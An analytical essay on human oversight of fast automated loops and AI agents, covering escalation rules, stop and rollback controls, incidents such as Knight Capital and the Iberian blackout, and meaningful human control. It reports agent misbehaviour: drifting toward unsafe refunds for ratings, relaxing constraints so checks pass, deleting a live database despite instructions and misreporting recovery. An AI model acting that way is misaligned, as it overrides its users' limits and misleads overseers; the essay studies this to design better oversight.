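Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and gave it 10 test questions after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after refunding a customer who made an unreasonable request. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A reviewer who checked only at rounds 50 and 100 would have found the change 40 rounds late.

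In another test, a coding agent summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. With these strategies available, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9 per cent. These were 2025 models and some of the tests were small, so the numbers may not hold for current agents. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines agents that learn only through stored experience, so any drift must come from how they build and use memory rather than from retraining. An organisation that reviews an agent only when the supplier releases a new model would miss this drift.

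An agent can also change the problem it is solving. Zhang and colleagues describe a grid agent that can't find a schedule within all the limits, so it relaxes one of them. A later check against the relaxed limits finds no violation. They propose listing in advance which limits the agent may relax, and having separate software check the problem as well as the solution. On the online service, a manager that can't reach 200 milliseconds with 200 servers should not be able to change either number.

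*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a similar protection for company agents. Each skill has a trust level, ranging from drafting only to acting freely with later audit. No AI agent can change this level. A fixed program may lower it after a serious decline in performance, but only a person may raise it. This is a position paper and does not test the design.

Even if the trust level is protected, agents in this design may revise a skill's instructions, so a skill could keep its full trust after losing the behaviour that earned it. Zhang and colleagues' rule of retesting after every change in memory would close this gap, but an agent that learns from every task would need constant retesting. It may be more practical to hold new lessons until the next review. A person could then reject a lesson such as "Refunds earn high ratings" before it affected another customer,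 although the agent would learn more slowly.

Holding lessons back also reduces the risk of oscillation. Larsen and Moghaddam describe three loops that share one store of knowledge, with actions taking seconds, skill revisions days, and policy changes weeks. They warn that the loops can oscillate if skill revisions respond to random results or a policy review turns a passing event into a permanent rule.

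### An escalation condition that never fires

When an escalation condition stays silent, either nothing has gone wrong or the condition doesn't work. Google gives several examples of rules that look sensible and fail:

- A rule requires errors to persist for 10 minutes. The service fails completely for 5 minutes in every 10, and the timer resets each time. Each failure uses almost 12 per cent of the monthly budget.
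- A rule triggers when errors use the budget at more than 36 times the sustainable rate. A fault at 35 times that rate uses the whole budget in 20.5 hours without an alert.
- A service has a target of only 90 per cent, and a rule triggers when an hour's errors use 2 per cent of the budget. A total outage uses 1.4 per cent in an hour, so the rule can never trigger.

Engineers could expose the last of these before anyone relied on it by doing simple arithmetic with the worst possible reading. For the others, they can replay past incidents or simulate intermittent faults.

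Conditions that depend on the agent's own judgement are harder to test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact rule for when an agent should escalate:

p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds B

Here p is the estimated chance of success, τ is a confidence threshold and B is a spending limit. Software outside the agent can check an action against a list of irreversible ones and add up costs. But if p is the agent's own estimate, an agent that is confidently wrong never triggers the confidence threshold. The spending limit also has to apply to the running total, or the agent can exceed it through many small purchases.

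*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents judge when they need help. It used 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed, made vague or contradicted. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 75 to 89 per cent of tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask a simulated person questions.

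One unresolved gap is enough to fail a task, but the models also did poorly when gaps were counted individually. The best model resolved only about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks, and none resolved half of those in the programming tasks. Some models formed wrong beliefs without detecting that anything was missing, while others detected their uncertainty and still made errors. Training improved a smaller model's judgement, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task, so this weakness may shrink. For now, a designer shouldn't make an agent's own uncertainty the only condition for escalation.

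People can also suppress an escalation condition on purpose. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mentions that OpenTable can adjust the escalation thresholds for its customer-service agents when it is short of staff. That keeps the queue manageable, but it reduces escalations when people are busiest, which may be during an incident. Staff should at least record the change and set a time for it to expire.

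If a condition normally triggers an alert about once a week at random, the chance of four weeks without one is about 2 per cent, so a month without an alert is a good reason to test the condition. For a condition that detects a rare disaster, a long silence is expected even when it works, so engineers have to test it with a planted event.

### The illusion of control

An organisation can have a detailed agenda, regular inspections and a complete record of revisions without any of them changing how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues treat this illusion of oversight as the most immediate objection to their proposal. They reply that it can at least be recognised. A real agenda gives reasons instead of boxes to tick, inspectors doing a real inspection look for patterns across many actions, and the person in charge has to answer for the results even if the paperwork is in order. They concede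 that none of this prevents the illusion.

Their definition of tracking suggests a more direct test. The group leader could delete the sentence about students from a copy of the agenda and run both versions on the same week of simulated messages. If the agent declines the same meetings both times, the sentence had no effect in that test. The test can't show that the rule is a good one.

Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that inspection takes time, and that a sound design will fail if the person responsible gets no support. At 30 items an hour, the secretary agent handles 1,200 in a 40-hour week. In one hour of inspection, at a minute per item, the group leader can read 60 of them, or 5 per cent. For the rest she needs summaries, such as the share of requests declined for each kind of correspondent. Separate software should produce those figures from the calendar and the mail log, since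 an agent that reports unfinished work as complete can't be trusted to report on its own refusals.

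## Stopping, slowing and undoing an automated loop

The secretary agent's supervisor can correct it at her next inspection, but an operator who sees the manager removing servers during a busy evening needs a quicker way to intervene. The operator is on the loop and has a veto, but the manager completes 30 more cycles in the 5 minutes before the veto takes effect. The damage from those cycles depends on how fast the manager can change the system, whether software can stop it sooner, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

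### Four ways to intervene

| Intervention | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The loop takes no more actions until a person restarts it | A safe state, in which the managed system can go without control for as long as people need |
| Pause | The loop waits for a set time and then resumes | A trigger that acts faster than the harm, and a state that stays safe during the wait |
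| Rate limit | The loop keeps running, but each cycle can change only so much | A cap low enough that many bad cycles do tolerable damage |
| Rollback | A person or program restores an earlier state | Reversible actions, and an earlier state that still works |

Whether a state is safe depends on how long it has to last. If the operator switches the manager off at 3 a.m., the service keeps its 100 servers and will probably run well until morning. At 8 a.m., the service might have 20 spare servers and rising demand that uses 2 more each minute, so the operator would have 10 minutes to repair the manager or start adding servers by hand.

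A designer can also let operators veto an action before it happens, by having the loop send a notice and wait. Unlike an approval gate, this lets the action go ahead if nobody objects. The wait has to allow for slow responses, so an operator who averages 5 minutes might need 20. Delaying the deletion of old records by 20 minutes does little harm, but extra servers that arrive 20 minutes late may be useless.

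### A cap on each cycle

Suppose separate software lets the manager change capacity by at most 1 per cent per cycle. At noon, a fault makes the manager add servers as fast as the cap allows. When the operator's response takes effect at 12:05, the service has:

100 × 1.01³⁰ ≈ 135 servers

The increase is 35 per cent rather than 30 because each step adds 1 per cent of a larger number than the last. If the fault removes servers instead, about 74 are left (100 × 0.99³⁰).

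| Cap per cycle | Largest increase in 5 minutes | Largest increase in 10 minutes | Time to double capacity when demand doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| 1% | 35% | 82% | 11 minutes 40 seconds |
| 5% | 332% | 1,768% | 2 minutes 30 seconds |

A lower cap gives the operator more time but also slows the manager's response to real demand. The designer can limit the delay by setting a lower cap for removing servers than for adding them, since a missing server slows the service for customers while an unnecessary one only costs money. If the service needs at least 80 servers, a 1 per cent cap lets a faulty manager go below that after 3 minutes 50 seconds, before the operator can stop it. A cap of 0.7 per cent on removals would leave 81 servers at 12:05.

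A rate limit gives much less protection when each step cannot be undone. A faulty clean-up job capped at 1 per cent of the remaining records per cycle could still delete 26 per cent of the customer database in 5 minutes.

### Five seconds in the futures market

Financial exchanges use automatic pauses because prices can collapse before anyone understands why. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, one such pause stopped a fall in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The times below are Eastern.

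| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund manager's algorithm begins to sell 75,000 contracts |
| 2:32–2:45 p.m. | The algorithm sells about 35,000 of them, worth about $1.9 billion |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The price falls 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange's software pauses trading for 5 seconds |
| After the pause | The price steadies, then rises by more than 40 points |
| 2:51 p.m. | The algorithm stops selling |

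The price fell about 1.2 per cent in that half-second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. By then, orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The gap between the best prices to buy and sell, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5.

The five-second pause gave traders and their programs time to place new orders, though it was too short for a person to diagnose the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased after the pause and buying interest grew. The pause helped without stopping the fund manager's algorithm, which had contributed to the fall and kept selling for more than five minutes into the recovery.

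But the pause covered only the futures contract. Buyers also disappeared for many individual shares, some of which traded for as little as a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments before. This was a form of rollback, and it was easier because share trades then took three days to settle, so most of the money and shares had not yet changed hands.

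In June 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a trading pause long enough for people to act. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that every US exchange had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

From 2013, a rule called limit-up limit-down replaced it, adding a price limit that applies before any pause. The rule sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either side for large companies, and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A single mistaken order may therefore hit the band without stopping trading, while a lasting imbalance between buyers and sellers triggers a pause that gives people time to look for the cause.

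### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

A predictable trading halt could help cause the price fall that triggers it. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it, and if enough of them do, the price reaches the threshold sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The usual example is China's stock market, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall in an index of large companies, and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, the index fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent within a few minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

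The US equivalent has thresholds at 7, 13 and 20 per cent. It halted the whole market four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The market did not go on to reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of those days. This is some evidence against a rush, but prices had another 6 percentage points to fall before the next halt, compared with 2 in China. Neither case shows what prices would have done without a halt.

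Halts can also make it harder to trade products linked to the paused ones. On 24 August 2015, the limit-up limit-down mechanism paused trading more than 1,200 times, often in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. An analysis published by the SEC found that options on the paused funds went longer without firm bids, even after accounting for the pauses themselves. The pauses may not have caused all of this, since the funds in the most trouble were the most likely to be paused.

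The magnet effect is mainly a risk when people or programs in the loop can profit from acting before a halt, which a server manager cannot. Disruption to connected systems is a more general risk. For example, if the online service pauses its manager, another team's software may keep sending the service traffic as if more servers would be added.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, had no automatic control that could halt its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a faulty update to the router cost the firm more than $460 million.

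In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still had an old routine that Knight hadn't used since 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once activated this routine, so on 1 August, orders carrying the signal started it again. The routine was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order. But Knight had moved the share counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting the routine, so it kept sending orders.

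Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it held in others. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $50 million even if an operator had stopped the router in 5 minutes.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old routine. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders.

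The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block trading. At the average pace of the incident, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from. An automatic limit on the router could have stopped new orders before anyone identified the source.

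Staff then made the problem worse by attempting a rollback. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers while orders were still arriving with the reused signal, which activated the old routine on those servers too. The old version had been safe only while nothing sent that signal. If Knight had first disconnected the router from the market, staff could have tested a repair without making more trades, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

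### Google's off-switch

Google had prepared an off-switch for the feature that brought down much of its cloud service on 12 June 2025, but engineers needed 40 minutes to find the cause and put the switch into effect. The feature was part of Service Control, which checks whether cloud requests comply with policies such as usage quotas.

Google added new quota checks on 29 May and released the code one region at a time. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the faulty part of the code never ran during this release because only a particular kind of policy change could trigger it. On 12 June, such a change was inserted with some fields left blank by mistake. The software couldn't handle the blanks, so it crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

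The table combines times from BTW Media's *One policy every region* and BestHub.

| Event | Time after the policy change |
|---|---|
| The policy reaches every region | Seconds |
| Engineers are investigating | Within 2 minutes |
| Engineers identify the cause | Within 10 minutes |
| The off-switch is ready to install | 25 minutes |
| The off-switch is in place | 40 minutes |
| The slowest regions recover | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes |

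Google diagnosed the problem in ten minutes, compared with two hours for Cloudflare, but took another half hour to deploy an off-switch it had already built. An off-switch that has to go through a normal software release is subject to its delays.

Switching off the faulty checks also didn't restore every region at once. In large regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. Amazon's servers had a similar problem a few months later, when too many tried to renew their leases after the DynamoDB outage. A restart needs its own rate limit to avoid such a surge.

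Google had limited how quickly the code spread but had put no such limit on the policy data. According to a copy of Google's report kept by Ventrata, a customer, Google concluded that a feature flag would have caught the fault before it reached customers. A feature flag lets engineers turn new code on gradually, starting with internal projects.

Google could also have released the policy in stages. If it had applied the policy to one region and waited 10 minutes, engineers could have found the cause before a second region failed. Covering 40 regions one at a time with the same wait would take six and a half hours, which may be too slow for an urgent quota change. Doubling the number of regions after each wait would take an hour and would still test the policy on a single region first.

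### A grid that nobody can pause

An exchange can close for five minutes and a broker can disconnect from the market, but a national power grid has to keep running. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power.

The collapse began with high voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that lightly loaded power lines tend to raise the voltage. Operators lower it with equipment that absorbs reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Reactive power doesn't travel far well, so the equipment has to be near the problem. That day, only 10 conventional power stations in Spain were helping to control voltage, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. Operators had told another station to connect, but it was not ready in time.

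Power and voltage began to oscillate at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators stopped the oscillations by reconnecting power lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. But each measure also raised the voltage. It was still within limits at 12:32, when it began to rise quickly.

This timeline is based on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

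| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
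| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

The final separation came 27 seconds after the loss of the transformer. Each disconnection made another more likely because Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, so the voltage rose and other plants' protection systems disconnected them too. Disconnection is a safe state for one plant, but the grid needed those plants to hold the voltage down. Some also disconnected at voltages that Spanish rules required them to withstand.

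Operators in Spain controlled both shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, and capacitors, which raise it, by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of shunt reactor capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E reports that operators couldn't connect the rest in time. In France, according to Bialek, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly. pv magazine reports that Spanish operators also lacked a real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied.

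Even an alarm might have come too late if it used the criteria for classifying incidents. According to an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage was above 110 per cent of normal for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. That rule may be sensible for classifying incidents afterwards, but an alarm with the same delay would not have sounded at any point during the collapse.

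Automation didn't help when it responded to the wrong problem. As the frequency fell, software disconnected some customers, the standard response to a shortage of generation. This removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and raised the already high voltage further, although Bialek notes that blocking the cuts would not have prevented the blackout. More heavy spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid either, according to a passage of the final report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

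Accounts of the panel's advice on shunt reactors differ in strength. Power Magazine reports that grid operators should put them under automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation to analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. Other recommendations would also move fast decisions to machines:

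- Generators should adjust their reactive power automatically in response to voltage, wherever possible.
- Emergency systems should detect and respond to fast changes in voltage as well as in frequency.
- Tighter connection rules or controller settings should smooth sudden changes in power output. This is a rate limit, and some Spanish plants had been changing output so abruptly that the effect was like flipping a switch.

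People would still have to make sure beforehand that enough voltage-control equipment was available. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, maintains that it "did not fail" and that many of the recommendations are already in place or under way. In October 2025, it began authorising renewable plants to help control voltage.

The automatic disconnection from France stopped the disturbance from spreading to the rest of Europe. But restoring Spain's grid took up to 16 hours, almost 700 times as long as the collapse. Engineers had to restart power stations and rejoin separate areas piece by piece. Attempts to restart several regions from within failed, so those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours.

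### An agent that deleted a live database

Unlike a power grid, a database can often be restored from a saved copy. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran commands that deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin found out only afterwards. The agent then told him that a rollback couldn't recover the data, but he tried one anyway and recovered it.

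The agent had been told not to change anything, but it still had the access to do so. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation between the databases that agents use for development and the live ones. Recovery was possible because Replit had kept an earlier state that the agent hadn't destroyed, and Lemkin didn't rely on the agent's account of what could be done.

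A backup restores only what existed when it was made. If the online service copies its customer records every hour, a mass deletion could lose up to an hour of changes. The company also has to keep copies for longer than it takes to notice the damage. Keeping only the last seven daily copies won't help if nobody notices the missing records for ten days. If the agent has permission to delete the copies, the same mistake could destroy them too.

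Designers can also delay the irreversible part of a deletion. A delete command can hide records immediately but leave them recoverable for 30 days. The agent can keep working, and people have a month to object instead of a few seconds.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 40,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original as it goes. An operator who stops it halfway leaves 20,000 records in each database, and the service may not work with either one. The agent could instead copy everything, check the result and delete the originals only at the end. Many databases can also group steps into a transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do.

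The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button, or a similar procedure, that halts them in a safe state. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), lawmakers have postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The paper also notes that many agents don't count as high-risk, and argues that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly because companies intend them to work largely without people.

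A stop button also can't reverse what an agent has already done outside its own system. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its operators could have restored the machine's old prices with a single command, but they would have had to ask whoever took the console to return it.

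## When can a person meaningfully intervene?

A person needs more than a working control to intervene meaningfully. The vending machine's operators could reset its prices at any time, but they could not recover the PlayStation with a command.

### Five conditions

An intervention in an automated loop is meaningful if the person:

1. can see that something is going wrong,
2. understands it well enough to choose a suitable response,
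3. has time to respond before the harm becomes irreversible,
4. has the authority to act, and
5. can take an action that has the intended effect.

Each condition can fail while the other four hold. Suppose that at noon a fault makes the manager start removing servers from the online service, and an alert goes out at once. At 12:08 fewer than 80 servers will be left, and the service will start permanently losing customers' orders. The on-call operator recognises the fault, is allowed to switch the manager off without asking anyone, and does so by 12:05. The switch works, and the service loses no orders. Any one of the following changes would have made the intervention fail.

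| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| See | The alert goes to an address that nobody reads |
| Understand | The operator mistakes the removals for planned maintenance |
| Time | The manager removes 10 servers a minute and passes the danger point just after 12:02 |
| Authority | Only a director may switch the manager off, and the director is on a flight |
| Effect | The switch stops one copy of the manager while a second copy keeps removing servers |

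A faster operator could have saved the orders when the manager removed 10 servers a minute, but speed would have made no difference with a second copy running. An operator who lacks authority often runs out of time while waiting for permission. If the director answers the phone but takes 10 minutes to decide, the operator gets permission after the orders have started to disappear.

In real incidents, several conditions tend to fail at once. At Knight Capital, staff missed the warning emails, couldn't tell where the unwanted shares came from and chose a repair that spread the fault. Even if each of the five conditions held in 90 per cent of incidents and the failures were independent, all five would hold in only 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

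### Oversight as a loop of its own

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a control loop around the automated system. Overseers monitor the system, assess risks against the goals of oversight, decide whether to intervene and do so if necessary. The effects of the intervention show up in the next round of monitoring. This loop is close to MAPE-K with people carrying out the steps, and its preconditions overlap with the five conditions.

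| Precondition | What it requires | Nearest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Relevant signs of trouble are accessible, and early enough | See, time |
| Information detection | The overseer notices them | See |
| Information interpretation | The overseer judges correctly what they mean | Understand |
| Oversight capability | The overseer has permission, skill and willingness, and coordinates with others | Authority, understand |
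| Intervention feasibility | An action exists that addresses the risk at an acceptable effort and cost | Effect, time |

A person who meets all five conditions can intervene but may not be willing to. For example, an operator whose employer penalises every unnecessary shutdown may hesitate for too long.

This framework has no separate precondition for time. Gaube and colleagues note that a short gap between a warning sign and a failure limits what an overseer can do, and their template for documenting oversight has entries for how often people monitor and intervene. But it has no entry for comparing the time a person needs with the time available. A company could complete the template for a loop that does its damage in 2 minutes and an overseer who needs 5 minutes to intervene. Recording both times would show that the overseer is too slow.

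The researchers applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The researchers did not test whether using the template makes oversight more effective.

They also divide oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch for patterns and have the system changed, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. Air traffic control shows why the slower layers matter, since aircraft in flight "cannot be parked or paused". A controller can reject a route that the software recommends, a supervisor can divide a crowded sector between controllers, and engineers can study logged errors and retrain the software. Some of this software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, so a supervisor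 who needs 5 minutes to divide a sector can act before it becomes crowded.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the principle without a detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply one. They began with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. It requires that the process behind a person's decision respond to reasons, which rules out someone with agoraphobia who sees good reason to go out and help a stranger but can't. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out someone whom others have brainwashed.

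For an automated system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, so it would behave differently if either changed.
- Tracing: at least one person who helped to design or use the system can understand what it does, and can also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

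A record of correct outputs is weak evidence of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies without error. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Nobody meets this condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen at the online service if the engineer who knew the manager's weaknesses had moved to another team without telling the operator about them.

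Neither condition requires a person to act shortly before the machine does. Some writers on weapons, including Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, argue that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough without an operator at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that commanders who follow those procedures will understand autonomous weapons well enough.

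They use aircraft collision avoidance to show how responsibility can lie in an earlier decision. Pilots normally defer to the automatic system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the system would allow a necessary override, but didn't, may be responsible for a collision that was unavoidable by the time the danger appeared. If the designers made that check impossible, they are responsible instead.

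Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines, while the five conditions apply to a particular occasion. A car that brakes by itself could satisfy tracking and tracing even though nobody can intervene in the braking. Conversely, an operator might be able to stop the wolf detector within a second and still have no influence over whether it relies on the animal or the snow to classify an image.

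Control also doesn't guarantee good results. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers may have meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is to blame.

### An argument for slow control

Control theory and this account of control together suggest an argument for how slow people can oversee fast machines. It is a reconstruction from both literatures, not any one author's:

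1. A human response takes a minimum time.
2. Some loops can cause irreversible harm in less time than that.
3. In those loops, a person who reacts to single events cannot prevent the harm.
4. People can still govern slower variables, provided that the fast loop is stable and the separation in speed holds.
5. Governing those variables is enough for meaningful control.

If all this is true, people can have meaningful control over a loop that is too fast for them to interrupt.

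The measured response times leave little doubt that people need a minimum time to respond, but a forecast can let them start before the harm begins. An operator who needs 5 minutes has plenty of time if the event is forecast 20 minutes ahead, however quickly it unfolds. The minimum prevents timely intervention only when nobody forecasts the harm early enough.

Some loops can do irreversible harm faster than people can respond. The final stage of the Iberian blackout took 27 seconds, and the hours people spent without power could not be undone. Whether a loop can do such harm depends partly on what its designers allow it to do. For example, a delay before permanent deletion keeps even a very fast fault reversible for a while.

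The claim about single events follows from the two before it, but only for the first harm. If a fault deletes one of 40 databases every minute, an operator who stops it after 5 minutes loses five and saves 35. If it deletes all 40 at once, reacting saves none of them. Baum and colleagues argue that a reviewer can also miss the harm in a series of individually reasonable actions, such as the secretary agent's refusals, so a faster reviewer would not necessarily do better.

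The power grid is good evidence for the claim about slower variables, since dispatchers work above much faster governors. Designers can check their systems against the speed ratio of 4 to 10 that Skogestad recommends. But people also need a slow variable that changes before the harm occurs, or that they can set safely in advance. In Spain, the amount of voltage-control equipment in service was such a variable. Operators had hours to arrange more of it, but no useful time once the plants began to disconnect. Other harms give no gradual warning. A database looks normal until the command that deletes it, so people can protect it only through permissions, backups and limits.

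The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that governing slow variables is enough. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and one in 100,000 causes irreversible harm. People might reduce the harmful decisions from ten a year to five by tightening the system's limits. They would then control how often it causes harm, but not whom it harms. That seems sufficient for a service that occasionally loses an order, but anyone who believes that a human must decide on each attack will say it isn't sufficient for a weapon. Control theory can't settle that disagreement, which is about what people owe to each person the weapon might kill.

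Even for the online service, the slow variables have to include what people care about. An operator who governs only average response time has no control over wrong prices, so tracking fails. Even if the operator governs the right variables, tracing fails if nobody understands how the limits affect the manager. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that people can control a loop they can't interrupt if its limits reflect their reasons, someone responsible understands it, and controlling the rate of that kind of harm is acceptable.

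### Why not slow the loop down?

The argument is needed only because some loops run too fast for people to intervene. Designers could slow more of these loops than they do. An approval gate, a delayed deletion or a trading pause gives people time by slowing the system.

Designers can also change the machine's surroundings so that it has to make fewer fast decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't safely deal with cyclists and pedestrians. The cars would still brake and steer just as quickly, but the hardest decisions would no longer arise.

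Slowing the loop fails where delay itself causes harm. Emergency brakes and grid protection are useful because they act immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that, with weapons, the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement commanders consider acceptable. A company whose competitors respond in seconds may feel similar pressure. Designers therefore need to compare, for each action, the harm that waiting would cause with the harm it would prevent.

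### Loops that learn or interact

Time-scale separation assumes that the fast loop stays much the same between a person's decisions. An agent that learns can change in that time, and several agents can behave differently together than each does alone. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, conclude that testing agents one at a time does little to predict how a group will behave. They cite experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents developed shared conventions and biases that no individual agent had.

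The number of possible interactions rises much faster than the number of agents. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Agents | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 24 | 276 |
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 200 | 19,900 |

At 10 minutes a test, checking 200 agents individually would take about 33 hours. Checking every pair would take more than 3,300 hours and still leave larger groups untested. Telukunta and colleagues describe a related paradox: the better a company gets at deploying agents automatically, the sooner the agents' interactions exceed its capacity to oversee them.

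They also classified publicly documented failures of agents in real use and found that 82 per cent involved more than one of four levels: the single agent, the group, the people supervising it and the operation of the whole fleet. They devised the four levels themselves, so the figure depends on where they drew the boundaries. But it fits the incidents at Amazon and Knight Capital, where other systems or the staff's response made a software fault worse.

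People can restore some of the separation by holding new lessons until the next review and by restricting which agents may communicate with each other or change the same thing. They can also monitor the group as a whole, for example by counting how many agents take the same unusual action in an hour. These measures reduce what the agents can do. A company that won't accept this reduction has no good reason to assume its slow overseers are in control.

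### Too few responses

The law of requisite variety, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is another reason to doubt a slow overseer. As Telukunta and colleagues explain it, a regulator that has to hold an important quantity steady needs responses as varied as the disturbances it faces.

A small case shows why. Suppose 12 kinds of fault can occur, the operator has 4 possible responses, and no response gives the same result for two different faults. Some response then has to serve for at least 3 of the faults, and it produces a different result for each. The operator can't hold the service to a single result, because:

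number of different results ≥ 12 / 4 = 3

The comparison looks much worse for the operator when the loop is fast. In the 5 minutes the operator takes to make one choice, a manager that can add servers, remove servers or do nothing in each of 30 cycles has 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible sequences of actions.

But the operator doesn't need a different response for every sequence. In nearly all of them, response time may stay close to its target because the manager absorbs most of the variation in demand. The operator has to deal only with what remains, such as a fault in the manager or demand beyond its limit. An unstable fast loop adds to the variety that reaches the operator, which is another reason to keep that loop stable.

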